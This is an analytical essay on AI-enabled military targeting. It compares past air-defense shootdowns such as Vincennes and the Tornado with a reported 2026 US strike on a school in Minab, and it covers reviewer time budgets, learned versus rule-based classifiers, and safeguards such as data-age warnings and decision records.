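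Air defense systems were selecting and engaging targets by themselves long before modern AI. Patriot and Aegis can both do so in their automatic modes, under written rules. There is little public evidence about whether either system now uses a learned classifier to label tracks. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that military AI so far mostly helps to identify unknown or moving objects. Labeling tracks is similar work, so a learned classifier would suit it, but that doesn't show that any air defense crew relies on one.

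The Pentagon and Anthropic have also disputed whether language models should take part in fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic's model Claude had supplied Maven's language functions, and the company's terms restricted its use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. In 2026, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop those terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labeled it a "Supply Chain Risk", according to CSIS. The Pentagon evidently wanted to keep the option open, but the dispute isn't evidence that it has built such a weapon. Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove people from decisions to strike.

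### The argument from precedent

Hawley complained in 2017 that people who promoted newer kinds of automation seemed either not to know the history of older systems or to think it irrelevant. Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that studies of military AI concentrate on its autonomy and overlook the fact that it will still be software. Both think the old accidents are a guide to the new risks. Their reasoning can be put as an argument with three premises:

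1. The earlier losses came from ambiguous inputs, little time, untested situations and poor understanding of the machine.
2. AI-enabled targeting shares these conditions.
3. Systems that share these conditions tend to fail in similar ways.

Militaries should therefore expect similar losses.

The four conditions describe the Tornado case well. They fit the *Vincennes* and *Gettysburg* cases less well, because both crews had useful information and several minutes or more to use it. Both crews also failed to follow up a colleague's correct suggestion, which could happen with any equipment. The four conditions leave out this cause, and better software may not remove it.

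AI-enabled targeting has to deal with ambiguous inputs. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. These figures measure how often objects were labeled correctly, not how often strikes hit the wrong target. They are also old, and CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024.

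The drop in bad weather is more informative than the average because it is an example of brittleness, meaning that a model can do well in the conditions it learned from and badly elsewhere. The Pentagon first trained Maven's models for Somalia on thousands of hours of drone footage from that country, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026). Such a model might do worse over a foggy port or a dense city, and its users would need to test it there to find out. Patriot crews had a similar problem in Kuwait in 2003, when they encountered false tracks that they had never seen in training.

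The third premise is reasonable, but it concerns only the kind of failure to expect. Patriot's two mistakes in 2003 are no basis for estimating how many mistakes Maven will make per thousand targets, because the machines, the tasks and the mix of real and false targets are all different. The argument supports looking for particular faults in AI-enabled targeting, but it can't support a forecast of how many people those faults will kill.

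### Written rules and learned classifiers

An engineer can read a written rule and work out what it will do. Suppose Patriot classified a track as an anti-radiation missile if the track was approaching the radar, descending, flying within a certain speed range and not replying to IFF. This rule is invented, though the real criteria did include the lack of an IFF reply. The engineer could see that a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder might meet all four conditions as it came in to land. The Army could then narrow the speed range or limit the rule to missiles that the enemy owned.

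A learned classifier contains no such list. During training, a computer adjusts a very large number of internal values until the program sorts its examples correctly. An engineer can't look through those values for the one that makes the program treat a missing IFF reply as hostile. Engineers mostly learn how the program behaves by testing it. They can change it by retraining it on new examples or by raising the score an object must reach to receive a label, but correcting one mistake may cause others. A fault like the one that led Patriot to misclassify the Tornado would therefore be harder to find in a learned classifier, and harder to correct without causing others.

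Written rules that go unchecked are no safer than a classifier nobody can interpret. Patriot's written rules gave the Tornado's crew no protection because the Army left the criteria broad even after tests had exposed the problem.

A military can also put written limits on the use of a learned classifier. For example, it could forbid a battery from firing at a supposed anti-radiation missile until a second, independent source confirmed the identification. That limit would work the same way whether an engineer had written the classifier or a computer had learned it. Waiting for confirmation would take time, though, which a battery under real attack may not have.

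### What better machines might have prevented

Better classification could have saved the Tornado. Friendly aircraft land after every mission, so developers could have trained a classifier on many recordings of their approaches, though on far fewer recordings of anti-radiation missiles. A classifier that compared the Tornado's whole approach with those recordings might have recognized it as a friendly aircraft, whereas Patriot's criteria classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

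The program could also have shown its uncertainty. A crew that sees "missile, 55 percent" has more reason to wait than a crew that sees only "missile". But the number would have to be calibrated, meaning that about 55 of every 100 objects with that score were missiles. Calibration is hard to check for rare events, and a program that had performed well in training exercises could be badly calibrated in Kuwait.

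The *Vincennes* case also suggests that people should sometimes rely more on machines. A program that compared the crew's reports of a descent with the ship's radar data could have flagged the contradiction, even without machine learning. The case gives weaker support for trusting a machine to classify aircraft as hostile, because Aegis made no such classification.

### A review budget

Air defense crews have little time because they believe something is about to hit them. People who plan attacks on buildings usually have much longer. Albergotti describes "deliberate targets", which analysts choose in advance from intelligence and satellite images. US Central Command has built its list of these targets over decades. Military lawyers examine the list, and reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. The commander usually sets the deadline for these targets, rather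 than the enemy.

Having more time to review targets is a major difference from the shootdowns, but a large number of targets can use up that time. A reviewer with a two-day review period has to divide it among all the targets.

Suppose a targeting system nominates 600 targets a day, and four reviewers work eight hours each. They have 4 × 8 × 60 = 1,920 minutes in total, or 3.2 minutes per target.

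| Nominations a day | Minutes per target with four reviewers | Reviewers needed for 30 minutes per target |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6.4 | 19 |
| 500 | 3.8 | 32 |
| 600 | 3.2 | 38 |
| 1,000 | 1.9 | 63 |

These target numbers are realistic. Al-Monitor (2026) cites a CSIS estimate that American forces settled into a pace of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks of war. Those figures count strikes, so the number of nominations would be higher if reviewers rejected any. The figure of four reviewers is an assumption, and a large headquarters may have many more.

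A reviewer could do the basic checks in 3.2 minutes if all the information was ready. Reading the label and the date of the latest intelligence might take 20 seconds, comparing a new satellite image with an old one 60, searching a list of protected sites 40, and looking up the building in public maps and business listings 60. Those checks would take 180 seconds in total, leaving 12 for the decision. The reviewer wouldn't have time to phone an analyst, request a new image or watch the site to see who goes in.

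Reviewing one doubtful target can use up the time allotted to several others. If 60 of the 600 targets need 20 minutes each, they take 1,200 of the 1,920 minutes, leaving 80 seconds for each of the other 540. That is less than half the time the basic checks require. Reviewers trying to meet the daily total therefore have an incentive to overlook doubtful cases.

Maven's supporters can reasonably reply that much of the old work was not review. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, the project's founding director, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time collecting data and 3 percent analyzing it. If that is right, 3.2 minutes of analysis once took about 107 minutes of total work (3.2 ÷ 0.03). Automating the collection could make three minutes of review much more useful than it sounds, but only if the program collects the right data. A reviewer with three minutes would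 struggle to notice what is missing.

Hawley wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system." The effect is much the same when a trained reviewer has no time to check anything. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September 2026 congressional hearing said human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

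The law also requires an attacking force to do more than sign off on its targets. The force must do everything feasible to verify that they are military (Human Rights Watch, 2026). What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A crew facing a missile that appears to be heading toward it can do little, but a headquarters that chooses the day of its attack can add reviewers, strike fewer targets or start with the ones it has checked most recently.

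### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, counts 156 civilians dead, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed. O'Connor compares the toll with that of Flight 655 and notes that press accounts blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The evidence for outdated intelligence and ignored warnings is much stronger than the evidence for overreliance on AI.

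The school had once shared a compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show a single site in 2013, but by 2016 a fence separated the two and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). An intelligence analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but the people choosing targets never saw the note, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarized by The Decoder. The New Arab also mentions that a surveillance tool detected the changes but its findings didn't reach the target database, which may be the same failure.

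Three sources told CNN that the targeting software also repeatedly warned users to re-verify old intelligence. According to Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" as they hurried to provide targets for the start of the war. The accounts are anonymous, but they are consistent with one another and with the satellite images on the main point, that the information was out of date.

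It is much less certain that AI chose the school. The Decoder reports that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that doesn't establish that the school was among them. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, thought the compound had probably come from the list people had compiled over many years. The Pentagon has not released its investigation.

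Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a closer look at the images or an internet search could have revealed the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings. This is plausible, but later reporting weakens the argument. Someone had already noticed the changes, and the software had warned that the intelligence was old. Another detector would have helped only if its findings had reached the database and commanders had acted on them.

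AI may have contributed indirectly by making it possible to prepare and strike so many targets in one day. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review targets that mistakes will follow. His inference is reasonable given the pace of the war, but to confirm it in this case, investigators would have to show that someone would have checked the school in a slower campaign.

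Of the older cases, *Vincennes* most resembles Minab, because in both, correct information existed but the people who needed it didn't receive it or use it. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the war had largely done what their programmers intended. Like Crowe's statement that Aegis "performed as designed", this may be true without addressing the problem, because a program can rank targets as intended even when one entry on the list is ten years out of date.

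### Other alleged errors

The evidence of AI's involvement is better for a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died. The survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and has not released the results of a second review.

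If the survivor is right, the classifier correctly detected the vehicle, but someone wrongly inferred that the people in it were a threat. Better object recognition, like better radar, can't reveal intent, and it gives people more objects to misjudge.

Shabibi also found that civilian harm in Somalia rose after Maven's models were introduced there in December 2017, and found no evidence for advocates' claim that AI had made strikes less harmful. This is a useful challenge to that claim, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the rise. More strikes or looser rules could also have increased civilian harm, and, as Shabibi acknowledges, the number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms in Iraq and Syria remains secret.

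The claim about the F-15Es lost over Kuwait in March 2026 is weaker still. New Lines Magazine presented the losses as a sign of the peril of AI systems, but it offered no evidence that AI played a part and said the cause might never become public. Even if a Patriot fired, its automatic functions don't necessarily use machine learning. The incident justifies asking what software the shooter was using, but it can't yet be counted as an AI error.

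### Requirements that follow from the cases

Reviewers need to see where a label came from, how old the data are and whether two reports share a source. The Minab school case is the clearest evidence that they need to see the age of the data. The Tornado's missing IFF reply and the F-14 label on the *Vincennes* screens show why they need to see sources, since a crew could easily have counted either one twice. The risk of double counting may grow as systems combine more data. CSIS reports that Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 sources in 2024.

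A classifier should also warn its users when an input is unlike anything in its training or tests. Without such a check, it may assign the input to the nearest category from its training, sometimes with a high score. Maven's poor results in bad weather and Patriot's false tracks in Kuwait support this requirement. However, people may ignore warnings. An operator on *Stark* had silenced an alarm that went off too often, and commanders bypassed the warnings before Minab. A warning should therefore have a consequence, such as holding back the target until someone has checked it again and recording the name of anyone who overrides the hold.

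The evidence that systems should make their modes clear comes mainly from Hawley's disputed account of mode confusion in the F/A-18 case, so it is weaker than the evidence from Minab that they should show the age of their data. The risk of mode confusion still applies to Maven, whose users can move from looking at an object to ordering a strike in the same program. This saves time, as CSIS points out. Designers can keep most of that benefit while making it obvious whether a button saves a target, recommends it or orders an attack.

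Off-script tests are necessary because operators and machines may both do well in expected situations. The Army's later tests of Patriot are the best evidence for this. The published evidence on Maven mostly concerns productivity. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people performed as well as one from the 2003 Iraq war with more than 2,000. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing the quality of judgment, but the reported exercise result doesn't include a rate of wrongly approved targets. A test of judgment would put a school in a former barracks, or a friendly vehicle among enemy ones, without telling the reviewers.

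Tests before a system enters service won't find everything. Hawley advises first-time users to expect "surprises" from automation and to allow a period for discovering what a new system can and can't do. That period should begin before a major air campaign, not during it.

The last requirement is to record decisions and examine them afterward. The *Vincennes* crew's reports of a descent and the cause of the F/A-18 loss remain in dispute, partly because of gaps in the recordings. For AI-enabled targeting, a useful record would include what the software recommended, which version was running, what the reviewer looked at and for how long, and who gave approval.

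Somebody then has to use the record. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". After Minab, the military finished the first two stages of its usual damage assessment within a week, according to Cohen. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts would have reviewed all the relevant intelligence. One official said a separate investigation was meant to replace that stage, while another source said both could have gone ahead at once. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, so commanders still choosing targets in Iran couldn't use it to avoid the same mistake.
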